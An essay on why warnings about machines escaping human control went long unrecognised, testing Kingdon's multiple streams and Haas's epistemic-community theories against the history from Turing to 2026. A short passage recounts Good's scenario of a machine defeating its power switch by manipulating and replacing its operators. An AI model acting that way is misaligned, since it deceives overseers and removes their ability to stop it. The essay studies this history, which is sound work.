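# Testing agenda-setting theories of how AI risk came to be recognised

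## The early warnings, the long silence and two theories about it

AI risk, in the narrow sense, is the danger that machines more capable than people escape human control. It is a narrower subject than AI ethics, which also covers issues such as bias and privacy. Mathematicians described the danger on the radio and in print in the 1950s and 1960s, when the best learning programs played checkers. AI researchers, newspapers and governments took it up widely only after about 2009.

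Political scientists know delays like this from other fields. Attention is scarce, and the standard question, as Signé (2026) puts it in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, is why some problems reach government agendas when most do not. Two theories of agenda-setting seem well suited to the case of AI risk. The multiple streams framework is about timing, and the theory of epistemic communities is about experts. Both can certainly be used to describe the delay, but it is much less clear whether either can explain it.

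### What the warnings contained

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, warned about thinking machines on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951 (the date in the Turing archive's catalogue). Most of the talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, defends the idea that a computer could behave like a brain. In a few sentences near the end, Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the upper hand, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought the species would feel greatly humbled. He compared the prospect to the chance that pigs or rats might supersede us, which he said troubles nobody because nobody expects it for millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly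 come within a thousand years.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied a mechanism that Turing had left out. His article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), described checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Because such machines work faster than people, people may understand what a machine is doing too late to stop it, even if they can in principle understand all of it. Wiener's example is a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine also pursues the purpose its makers gave it, which may not be the one they intended. If the rules for winning a war game do not match what a country really wants, a machine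 trained on the game may win on points in a way that destroys the country. The two problems make each other worse, because a wrong purpose does more harm when nobody can interrupt the machine in time.

Irving John Good, a British statistician, added the idea of self-improvement. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that a capable enough machine could design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow, ending in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Six years later he called this an intelligence explosion and described the first "ultraintelligent" machine as the last invention that people need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

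That proviso is the part that reads as a warning. But the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good was urging the project on at least as much as warning about it, and a later author who cites the paper may be citing it for the encouragement or for the warning.

The long silence was never complete. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) compiles a timeline of early ideas, from Samuel Butler's 1863 essay on machine successors to Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. It also includes a 1966 argument that nations would hand control to machines for fear of rivals who had already done so, and Good's 1970 call for an association to study the whole question. Muehlhauser chose entries for their novelty, so the timeline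 does not show how many people read them. Authors kept producing warnings, as the timeline shows, but the warnings were not taken up.

"Silence" is a slightly loaded word for this period, because some people heard the warnings and rejected them. Wiener complained in 1960 that many people had "pooh-poohed" the danger on the ground that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put in. People who reject an argument as silly leave different evidence from people who never encountered it, and a theory of the delay should account for whichever group was larger.

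Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, date the rapid growth of research and funding to after 2014, about half a century after Good's second paper. Recognition here means that a named group, such as AI researchers, the press or a government, treats AI risk as a problem deserving regular attention. Each group may have reached that point in a different year, and dating it is a separate problem.

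### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, published the multiple streams framework in 1984, in a study of the US federal government. He rejected the idea that policymaking follows a fixed order, in which officials notice a problem, their staff work out the possible solutions, and the officials choose the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that these three activities run as separate streams, each at its own speed, and that any of them may come first. Scotland's ban on smoking in public places is an everyday example.

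The *problem stream* holds the issues that compete for officials' attention, and importance alone does not secure it. A disaster can draw attention to an issue, but Kingdon thought the attention would seldom last unless the disaster strengthened an existing worry. Framing also matters a great deal. Cairney and Zahariadis note that over five decades people have understood tobacco as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harm that smokers were free to choose, as a harm to the public, and as part of an epidemic. Smoking in pubs becomes a matter for government only under the later framings.

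The *policy stream* contains the solutions. Researchers, officials and interest groups circulate proposals and revise them, often for years before anyone in power asks for them. A proposal survives if it would work, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, and has some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. For smoking, specialists developed some of the measures internationally, and the European Union, Britain and its devolved governments then adopted them.

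The *politics stream* consists of whatever gives decision-makers the motive and opportunity to act: the national mood, pressure from parties and interest groups, and changes of government. A health minister may accept that smoke is harmful and have a law already drafted, but still do nothing because the cabinet opposes it.

A *policy window* is a short period in which somebody can move an issue onto the agenda. Major change requires all three streams to come together while the window is open, and most windows close before anyone uses them. A *policy entrepreneur* is someone who spends time, money or reputation to push an issue up the agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe this work as showing a connection between a preferred solution and a problem already under discussion. Often the solution came first, and the entrepreneur has been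 waiting for a problem to attach it to.

Smith (2026), in *Smokefree Public Places Policy in Scotland*, finds that this reading of the Scottish ban broadly holds up, and that a policy window opened as the three streams aligned. The evidence comes from a 2024 witness seminar in which ministers, civil servants, advocates and researchers reconstructed the reform together. This method is good for learning who did what but weaker for learning whether the streams *had* to meet, because the participants all knew that the law had passed, and people looking back on a success tend to remember the things that came together.

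Kingdon suggests that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. Turing mentioned a power switch, and Good wrote that machines should have the aim of serving people, but a ministry could enact neither. A possible explanation of the delay, which could be tested and may prove wrong, is that the problem stream already contained ample warnings by 1960, but the policy stream contained almost no workable proposals for decades afterwards.

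### Haas's communities of experts

The second theory starts with officials who do not understand the problem they face. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argued that governments facing technical uncertainty turn to experts, often after a shock or crisis. The experts' view of the problem can then, he argued, shape what governments see as their own interests. Threats to the ozone layer were one of the special issue's cases. Few politicians had prior views about atmospheric chemistry, so experts had a lot of room to influence them.

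Haas's name for such a group is an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results;
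3. standards of proof, meaning criteria internal to the group for weighing and accepting knowledge in their field;
4. a policy aim, a set of practices directed at the problem in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

The definition is strict because Haas wanted to exclude groups that look similar. Economists as a whole share methods and a body of knowledge but not values, so they are a profession, though the Keynesians among them might qualify as an epistemic community. An interest group shares values and a goal but not an understanding of causes. Haas distinguished interest groups from epistemic communities by how they would behave if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on.

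Haas's theory concerns the influence of experts, not whether their advice is correct, so a historian can apply it to AI risk without first settling how dangerous AI is. However, Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept of epistemic communities had developed little since 1992 and that most research on it consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. A single case in which experts were active and policy changed cannot show that the change depended on them.

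The two theories address partly different questions, Kingdon's about when an issue reaches the agenda and Haas's about whose version of it does. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) combines them by placing epistemic communities inside the multiple streams framework. The combination is reasonable, but it gives historians more labels to choose from, and having too many is already the main difficulty.

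### Explaining and redescribing

Redescribing events means retelling them in a theory's vocabulary without ruling out any other course they might have taken, and it is easy to do by accident. The history Burden et al. tell has five main steps. Its main figures after Good are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

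| What happened | In Kingdon's vocabulary | In Haas's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Good described an intelligence explosion (1959, 1965) | A problem without a solution | A causal belief without a community |
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom founded their institutes (2000, 2005) | Entrepreneurs stock the policy stream | A community forms around shared values |
| Neural networks improved sharply (from 2012) | An event focuses attention on the problem | A shock makes officials uncertain |
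| Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014); Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it | The mood shifts and a window opens | The community's beliefs reach a wider public |
| Research and funding grew quickly | The streams join | Outsiders turn to the community for advice |

The accounts in both columns are plausible, but that is no evidence for either theory, because the same terms would fit other histories equally well. If governments had taken up AI risk in 1975, Good's proposed association would be the epistemic community, Wiener would be the entrepreneur, and some chess program of the period would be the focusing event. If nobody had taken it up even by 2026, the explanation would be that the streams never met and the experts never agreed among themselves.

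Four marks separate an explanation from a redescription. The first is that an explanation's terms can be measured independently of the outcome. The table dates the opening of the window to 2014 because attention grew afterwards, so "attention grew because a window opened" amounts to "attention grew because it grew". A historian needs some other sign that a window was open, such as a change of government or a shift in opinion polls, and has to be willing to find windows that were not followed by growing attention. Membership of an epistemic community also has to be identified without reference to later influence. If the list includes only people who later became influential, it is bound to show that members were influential. Studies in the multiple streams tradition have a poor reputation on this point.

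It also rules out some outcomes. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, observes that Kingdon's approach is popular because its flexible concepts apply in most contexts, and that this is also its weakness. The claim that attention depends partly on solutions, for example, rules out almost nothing. A stricter version would be that no government gives AI risk sustained attention before a workable proposal is in circulation, and one government that did so would refute it. Haas's remark about anomalies already rules out some cases, because a group that went on campaigning after its causal beliefs had collapsed would not be an epistemic community, whatever its members' credentials.

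A researcher should also write down what each theory predicts before reading the data. Everyone knows the outline of this history, so no one can now predict that attention would rise after 2009. But a researcher can still make predictions about material they haven't read or counted, such as letters in archives, the programmes of old conferences and the yearly share of newspaper articles that mention the danger. Someone who looks at the data first will find a focusing event near any rise in attention, because something is always happening in a field as busy as AI.

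The last mark is that the explanation does better than a rival. The obvious rivals are the capability account, on which recognition rose because AI systems became visibly more powerful, with no need for streams or communities, and the interest account, on which it rose because companies or funders gained from it. Burden et al. credit both *Superintelligence* and the progress of neural networks with drawing in talent and money. Since the two came within a couple of years of each other, we cannot tell from growth after 2014 which of them caused it. Earlier years offer a more promising test. In 1997, three years before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, a jump in capability that newspapers reported widely. If visible capability was enough, concern about losing control of machines should have risen at least somewhat in the late 1990s, whereas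 if recognition required an organised community of experts, the match should have been treated only as a story about chess.

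## Deciding what counts as recognition and when it happened

Researchers can't test a theory of why recognition came late without first saying when it came. If they choose the date afterwards, they can pick one that fits their theory. Someone who thinks that *Superintelligence* changed minds will pick 2014, someone who credits ChatGPT (the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022) will pick 2023, and each will find that attention grew at about the right time. The growth that Burden et al. date to the years after 2014 doesn't establish when recognition came, because it took place in a small specialist field, which can grow quickly while most AI researchers, newspapers and ministries ignore it.

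### A threshold for each group

A usable threshold specifies the group, what to count, the level the count must reach and how long it must stay there. The duration is needed because one week of alarming news does not amount to regular attention.

The natural way to measure recognition among AI researchers is to count papers. One possible threshold is that 1% of the papers at the main AI conferences deal with loss of control for three years in a row. The 1% figure is arbitrary, so a historian should fix it before counting and then repeat the test at, say, 0.1% and 5%. A theory that fits the date of recognition at only one threshold probably fits by chance.

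Surveys seem to be an easier substitute, but whether they show recognition can depend on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Among the 1,321 who gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Suppose recognition required half the field to see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share who did ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across the survey's different wordings, which puts the field on either side of that threshold.

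The choice of respondents can matter even more. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the same question, their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, probably largely because such events attract people who worry about AI. Vague wording also makes answers hard to interpret. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts saw about a one in three chance that machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, but "bad" covers many outcomes other than loss of control. And a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% without ever working on the problem. Surveys are therefore better used to check the count of papers than to replace it.

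For the press, the measure is a count of articles, and the threshold should be a share that lasts at least a year. The denominator determines what the share shows. The share of AI articles that mention loss of control shows how journalists understand AI, while the share of all articles shows how much coverage the danger gets compared with subjects such as wars and elections. The one-year condition is meant to exclude brief surges in coverage. For example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts soon dominated headlines and cable news, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That coverage would count towards the threshold only if it stayed high afterwards.

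Recognition is easiest to date in governments, because official bodies have founding documents. A reasonable threshold is the creation of a standing body with staff, a budget and a written remit that includes loss of control. A speech is too weak as evidence, and requiring a binding law may be too strict. The body's remit is a better guide than its name. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the United States took "safety" out of its own institute's name the same year, but these changes don't show that either government had stopped recognising the danger.

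Public opinion should stay out of all three thresholds. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 US adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This measures the national mood, which in Kingdon's theory helps to cause recognition by governments. Counting the mood as part of the outcome too would make the theory true by definition.

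### The dates on offer

The reaction to Bostrom's 2014 book is better evidence of recognition than its publication, which is a popular choice of date but shows only that somebody issued a warning. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (November 2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or thought them a distraction from nearer problems, not least because AI systems could barely guide robots to open doors. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". A leading magazine had given a long profile to a thinker whom much of the field dismissed. One profile can't establish that the press recognised AI risk before researchers did, but it is a good reason to date recognition separately for each group.

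Many leading AI researchers signed the open letter of January 2015, which shows that the subject had become respectable but not that researchers shared the fear. The signatories called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and people who thought Bostrom was wrong could happily support that.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023, was much blunter. Its signatories agreed, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as the three most cited AI researchers in history. The statement is still slightly too broad to show recognition of AI risk in the narrow sense, because AI might also cause extinction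 by helping people to make a pathogen. The list of signatories also doesn't show how many researchers declined to sign.

Government recognition can be clearly dated to November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. *Timeline of AI safety* records that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the resulting declaration, and that Britain and the United States launched their AI safety institutes that year. The institutes meet the threshold, but the declaration does not because it needs neither staff nor a budget. A lower threshold would give an earlier date, because the same timeline mentions the Obama administration's efforts to understand the subject in 2016.

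The markers of 2025 and 2026 are more often about control itself. Campaigners launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that two months later Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control very soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey is better evidence about the field than any list of signatories,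 although people may want a slowdown for reasons other than control, such as jobs.

On the government side, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. They said that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The original signatories did not include the United States or China, both of which had signed the Bletchley Declaration. On 9 November, governments and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

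The table gives some of these dates as delays. The 2009 entry is for a panel that the field's main professional association convened in 2008–09. The press has no row because applying its threshold requires counting articles over many years.

| Group | Threshold | First met | Years since Turing's talk (1951) | Years since Good's call for an association (1970) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | A professional association convenes a panel | 2009 | 58 | 39 |
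| AI researchers | Many leading researchers sign a letter on safe AI | 2015 | 64 | 45 |
| AI researchers | The most cited researchers sign a statement on extinction | 2023 | 72 | 53 |
| Governments | An administration looks into the subject | 2016 | 65 | 46 |
| Governments | A standing official body exists | 2023 | 72 | 53 |
| Governments | An international institution can verify compliance | Not by September 2026 | At least 75 | At least 56 |

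Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest one met so far adds 14 years to the delay between first warning and recognition. Counting from Turing's talk instead of Good's proposal adds 19, so the choice of first warning makes more difference than the choice of threshold. A much later starting point is also possible. *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued by three civil-society groups (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect) during the UN General Assembly, dates researchers' warnings to "more than a decade" ago. If the count starts there, governments took only about ten years to recognise the risk.

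### Whether there was a delay

A gap between a warning and its recognition is a delay only if people should have acted sooner. A historian therefore has to decide when recognition became warranted, given what people could have known at the time.

Good's forecast supports the case that the early silence was reasonable. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. A ministry that believed him would have spent 35 years preparing for a machine that didn't arrive. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted the forecast and offered his own, that superhuman intelligence would come between 2005 and 2030. He also repeated a critic's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, a record that gave officials reason to discount the next forecast.

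Expert opinion about hardware was not much help either. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, where participants broadly accepted that a machine could think but disagreed about how far computers were from matching the raw power of the brain. Most thought it would take ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand, and another suspected they might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

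Burden et al. side with the sceptics for this period. The astronomer Martin Rees compared belief in a coming singularity, the point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding, to belief in the Rapture. Burden et al. call his scepticism "perfectly reasonable", because the early ideas had no formal framework or observations behind them. If recognition became warranted only in 2012, when neural networks began to improve sharply, researchers took three years to sign an open letter and governments took eleven to found institutes. A theory of delay would then have little to explain, and the timing is roughly what the capability account would predict.

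Good had answered part of this in advance. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, argued that his proposed association was worth having "even if the chance" of an early machine was small, because the repercussions would be so enormous. He hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The failure of his forecast does not refute this argument, which amounts to a comparison of expected benefit with cost. Preparation is worthwhile if

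p × r × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the machine arrives in the period, *r* is the fraction by which early preparation would cut the expected loss if it does, *L* is the size of the loss and *c* is the cost of preparing. Take some deliberately cautious figures for 1970: a 1% chance, a reduction of one part in a thousand, and a loss of $1 trillion, about a year of American output and far too little for human extinction. The product is $10 million. That would pay for an association and a good many conferences, but not for anything on the scale of the Apollo programme.

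Good's argument covers the chance and the size of the loss, so the disagreement is about *r*. A defender of the silence can say that nobody in 1970 knew enough about the machine to prepare for it, but I think this is too strong, given Good's own paper. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good explained why a power switch might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, arrange good pay for them, select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that designers had to watch the machine's "motivation". He reached this conclusion without any working system to study, so some useful preparation was possible.

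A harder objection is that the same arithmetic would justify preparing for many unlikely catastrophes. Officials cannot attend to all of them, and in 1970 Good had an argument but no observations for putting this one ahead of the rest.

The response that AI risk warranted probably grew over time. A small association cost little enough to be worth having by 1970, whereas a government institute may not have been worth having until the 2010s. Nothing much like Good's association existed until Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the professional panel followed in 2009. On this reading, specialists were thirty or forty years late and governments perhaps only a few. This is a problem for both theories, because Kingdon and Haas set out to explain what governments do, and most of the delay was among specialists.

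### Warnings picked with hindsight

Every starting date so far comes from a warning that now looks right. People who already cared about AI risk looked for earlier warnings and recognised them by their resemblance to current ideas. Muehlhauser, for example, files a 1947 story about oppressively helpful robots under "perverse instantiation" and a 1977 novel about a computer worm under "treacherous turn", both terms from Bostrom's then-forthcoming book. *Timeline of AI safety* repeats Muehlhauser's description of the 1977 novel word for word, so it is not an independent check. Its compilers also tried to include everything important before 2000 and were more selective afterwards, so the number of entries per decade is not a reliable measure of how concern grew.

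Selection also happens inside a single text. In the 1970 paper that contains the proposal for an association, Good also sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. A reader in 1970 had no obvious way to tell which of these ideas deserved a minister's attention. In his 1965 paper, Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that looks impressive in 2026. Anyone who quotes that guess and omits the failed forecast makes Good's contemporaries look less perceptive than they were.

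Writers have treated the same paper's opening plea for the machine in much the same way. Gizmodo pointed out that those who reproduce the paragraph on the intelligence explosion almost always leave the plea out. Rough Type's *The last invention* contrasts Good's hope, formed under the threat of nuclear war, with the fear that his idea now inspires, and suggests that this shift may reflect a change in us more than in the machines. If so, later readers partly turned Good into someone who gave a warning, and some of the "early warnings" are a product of the recognition they are supposed to predate.

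The remedy is to choose warnings by a rule that ignores how things turned out. A historian could take every article about the future of computing in a fixed set of journals from 1950 to 1975 and record each danger mentioned, including unemployment, accidental war and dangers that never materialised. If 2 articles in 200 mention loss of control, the silence needs no special theory, because most ideas with so few advocates are ignored. The silence would be puzzling if 40 articles mentioned it and other dangers with as much support reached governments within a decade.

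## Stating the multiple streams account so that it can fail

Political scientists have applied the multiple streams framework hundreds of times but have seldom tested it. In *A River Runs Through It*, Michael Jones and colleagues (2016) found 1,933 articles since 2000 that cited the framework, but only 311 that applied it. Of these, 88% were qualitative, and only 34% used all five parts (the three streams, the policy window and the policy entrepreneur). Most authors used the concepts as metaphors, and different authors often meant different things by the same terms. DeLeo and colleagues repeated the search for 2014 to 2022 and found 3,459 citing articles and 334 applications, of which they classed 12 as technology policy.

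The framework is popular partly because it is easy to use. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, point out that a researcher can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and produce a publishable case study without a codebook or a hypothesis. They examined 41 articles, most from a leading proponent's list of good recent work. Few connected their findings to wider policy theory in any depth, and some did not show a full grasp of the framework's own concepts.

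Cairney and Zahariadis report a harsher criticism, that the framework serves as a "deus ex machina" in arguments made after the event. Weak case studies introduce a policy window whenever the explanation needs one. Proponents have largely accepted the complaint and tried to repair the method. DeLeo and colleagues wrote their 2024 book as a single guide to the framework's hypotheses and measures. In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg concede that some scholars will go on telling stories, but add that these scholars can no longer claim to lack the tools to do better.

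### What a researcher has to observe

The most useful of these tools is a set of rules for case studies. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, reduce the framework to one core hypothesis: an issue is more likely to reach the agenda if a policy window opens, the three streams are ready, and a policy entrepreneur is pushing for the change. (Zohlnhöfer, Herweg and Zahariadis (2022), in *How to conduct a multiple streams study*, published the guidance as a chapter.)

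Because the hypothesis is only about what is "more likely", a single success with a part missing would not contradict it, and neither would a single failure with every part in place. Testing it against a history with only a handful of cases therefore requires stricter claims. One is that no issue reaches the agenda without all five parts. The other is that every issue with all five parts reaches it. Kingdon's followers need not accept the second claim, but if they reject it they should say what else an issue needs.

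A window can open on the political side or the problem side. The political signs are a change in the government or parliament, even the replacement of a single minister, and a shift in the national mood. On the problem side, an indicator must worsen, a programme must miss its goals, or a disaster or similar event must occur. Policymakers must also consider the matter relevant, and Herweg and colleagues suggest judging this by asking whether politicians feared for their re-election. For example, Gerhard Schröder's government in Germany had promised to cut unemployment to a specific number, but addressed the issue only half a year before the next election.

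The problem stream is ready when somebody has persuaded policymakers that a condition is a problem they ought to deal with. An alarming fact is not usually enough, so the researcher should look for speeches, interviews or memoirs in which policymakers describe the condition that way. This rule is hard to meet for AI risk. Muehlhauser's timeline shows that authors issued warnings, but gives little evidence of whether any minister believed them.

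The policy stream is ready only if at least one proposal passes Kingdon's tests of feasibility, values, cost and receptivity, and is known to other specialists. The second condition follows from Herweg and colleagues' definition of the policy community, which counts people as members if they contribute ideas that other members are aware of.

The politics stream requires one well-placed person, such as the responsible minister, to back the proposal and be willing to assemble a majority for it, though the majority doesn't have to exist yet. The mood matters as policymakers perceive it, and their perception can be wrong. A study of Schröder's labour reforms used memoirs to show that key figures had misjudged the mood.

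Researchers identify an entrepreneur by what he or she does. One study of American greenhouse gas rules identified Lisa Jackson, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, as one because she had given far more speeches on climate change than her predecessor. The number of speeches is a good measure because it doesn't depend on whether the entrepreneur succeeds.

The rules still leave some room for fitting the evidence to the outcome. When a window opens on the problem side, the same disaster or report satisfies two conditions, that a window is open and that the problem stream is ready. Herweg and colleagues also suggest judging an entrepreneur's negotiating skill by how well he or she used strategies for joining the streams, which is hard to assess without knowing whether the streams joined. They admit that researchers have no agreed way of observing the joining itself.

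### A field without elections

Most of the delay in recognising AI risk was among specialists, so the framework has to work for a scientific field as well as for a government. Its origins make this extension easier to justify. Kingdon borrowed from the "garbage can model", an account of how organisations with unclear goals and shifting membership make decisions, which was first applied to universities. Researchers have since applied the framework well beyond national governments, including to the International Olympic Committee. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg describe a version for autocracies, in which a proposal's prospects depend mainly on whether the leader is likely to approve of it.

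One review found that every study of European Union policymaking had defined the politics stream differently, which made the studies almost impossible to compare. Anyone who adapts the framework to AI research should therefore settle the definitions before looking at any case. The table gives one possible set.

| Element | In a government | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Ministers and legislators | Programme committees, funders, presidents of scientific societies |
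| Agenda | Subjects that officials are attending to | Conference sessions, calls for papers, grant programmes |
| Solution | A draft law or a new official body | A research problem that a doctoral student could start on |
| Mood | What politicians believe voters think | What leading researchers believe their colleagues think |
| Political window | An election or a new minister | A new society president or head of a funding agency |
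| Problem window | A disaster, a worsening statistic, a failing programme | A startling result, an accident, a critical review |

The solution is the least familiar entry. A government can pass a law, but a research field mostly needs a problem to work on, and a paper that says only that machines may escape control does not give a doctoral student one. Kingdon's tests carry over fairly well. A research problem is feasible if it can yield results in a few years, affordable if an ordinary grant would cover it, and acceptable if researchers can work on it without telling colleagues that their life's work is dangerous.

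Society presidents also fit the framework well. Eric Horvitz became president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2007, and the association convened its panel on the long-term future of AI during his term. By the table's rule, his arrival opened a political window without any accident or famous chess match. This case mildly supports the framework, but the support would be stronger if someone had checked what happened under earlier presidents.

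The framework is hard to apply to a research field in some respects. Programme committees change every year, so if any change of decision-makers opened a window, the window would always be open and would explain nothing. The table therefore counts only changes of presidents and heads of funding agencies. Researchers also choose many of their own topics, so attention to a subject can grow one paper at a time without any committee decision. In that case the streams do not have to meet at any particular moment, and the framework would be irrelevant to the field rather than wrong about it.

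A more awkward problem is that solutions and recognition overlap. If recognition is measured by the share of conference papers on loss of control, a paper that proposes a workable research problem counts as both part of the solution and part of the result. The obvious remedy is to count a proposal as a solution only if it circulated at least, say, three years before the rise in papers it is meant to explain. This would exclude some real causes, because good research ideas can catch on within months, but that is acceptable when testing a theory in which solutions are prepared slowly before a sudden opportunity.

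Finally, the framework assumes that the streams run more or less independently, yet in a research field the same people take part in all of them. One person may sit on the programme committee, write papers and complain about the state of the field. Herweg and colleagues allow one person to fill two roles, but if everybody fills all of them, separating the streams adds little to the explanation.

### Windows that opened and closed

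Including failed windows gives a study something to compare the successes with. Herweg and colleagues recommend an older study by Nikolaos Zahariadis of the privatisation of British Rail, which Parliament approved in 1993. Zahariadis compared six windows between 1974 and 1992 to see what differed when the attempt succeeded.

The trouble is that a theory with many parts explains failure too easily. Suppose that each stream is unready half the time, whatever happens to the issue, and that an entrepreneur is absent half the time as well. If these are independent, a researcher who picks open windows at random will find at least one part missing in

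1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16

of them, or about 94%. Finding a missing part in a failed window is therefore almost no evidence for the theory. It would be much better evidence if the *same* part, named in advance, turned out to be missing every time. On the same assumptions, that would happen by luck in four windows out of four only about 6% of the time.

One prediction of this kind is that the policy stream was nearly empty for decades after 1960. Four episodes before 2009 provide a first test of it.

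In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, who concluded that the field had delivered far less than its promoters had promised. British funding shrank. In Kingdon's terms, the review was feedback on a disappointing programme, which can open a window. Some researchers did see a danger. Donald Michie, who led AI work at Edinburgh, had polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and among those who answered a question about an eventual takeover by machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. A proposal also existed, because Good had suggested his association three years earlier, and it would have cost little. But the council had just read that AI barely worked, so it had no reason to guard against AI's success. The missing part was a receptive decision-maker,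 and anyone who read the review at the time could have seen that.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles that would have depended on computers reacting within minutes. This window attracted entrepreneurs. A group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility campaigned against the plan, and David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. The window also produced a solution in 1987, when Congress barred spending on command systems that would let such a defence fire on missiles early in their flight without a human decision. The episode mostly lacked the right problem, because the critics feared software that would fail, whereas AI risk concerns machines that are too capable. A coder in 1985 could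 have known this from the critics' own papers. Still, Wiener had worried about machines that act too fast for people to intervene, and someone who follows him might score the 1987 law as a small success.

Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 was striking, but it is doubtful that it opened a window. No politician's re-election depended on chess, so the event was not relevant enough under the rule in Herweg and colleagues' guidelines. This reading favours the framework, because a window that never opened cannot count as a failure. If the researcher decides that the match did open a window, the missing part is probably a workable proposal. There was at least one energetic warner, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, whose book *March of the Machines* came out the same year. Finding out whether any workable proposal was circulating would require searching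 the period's journals.

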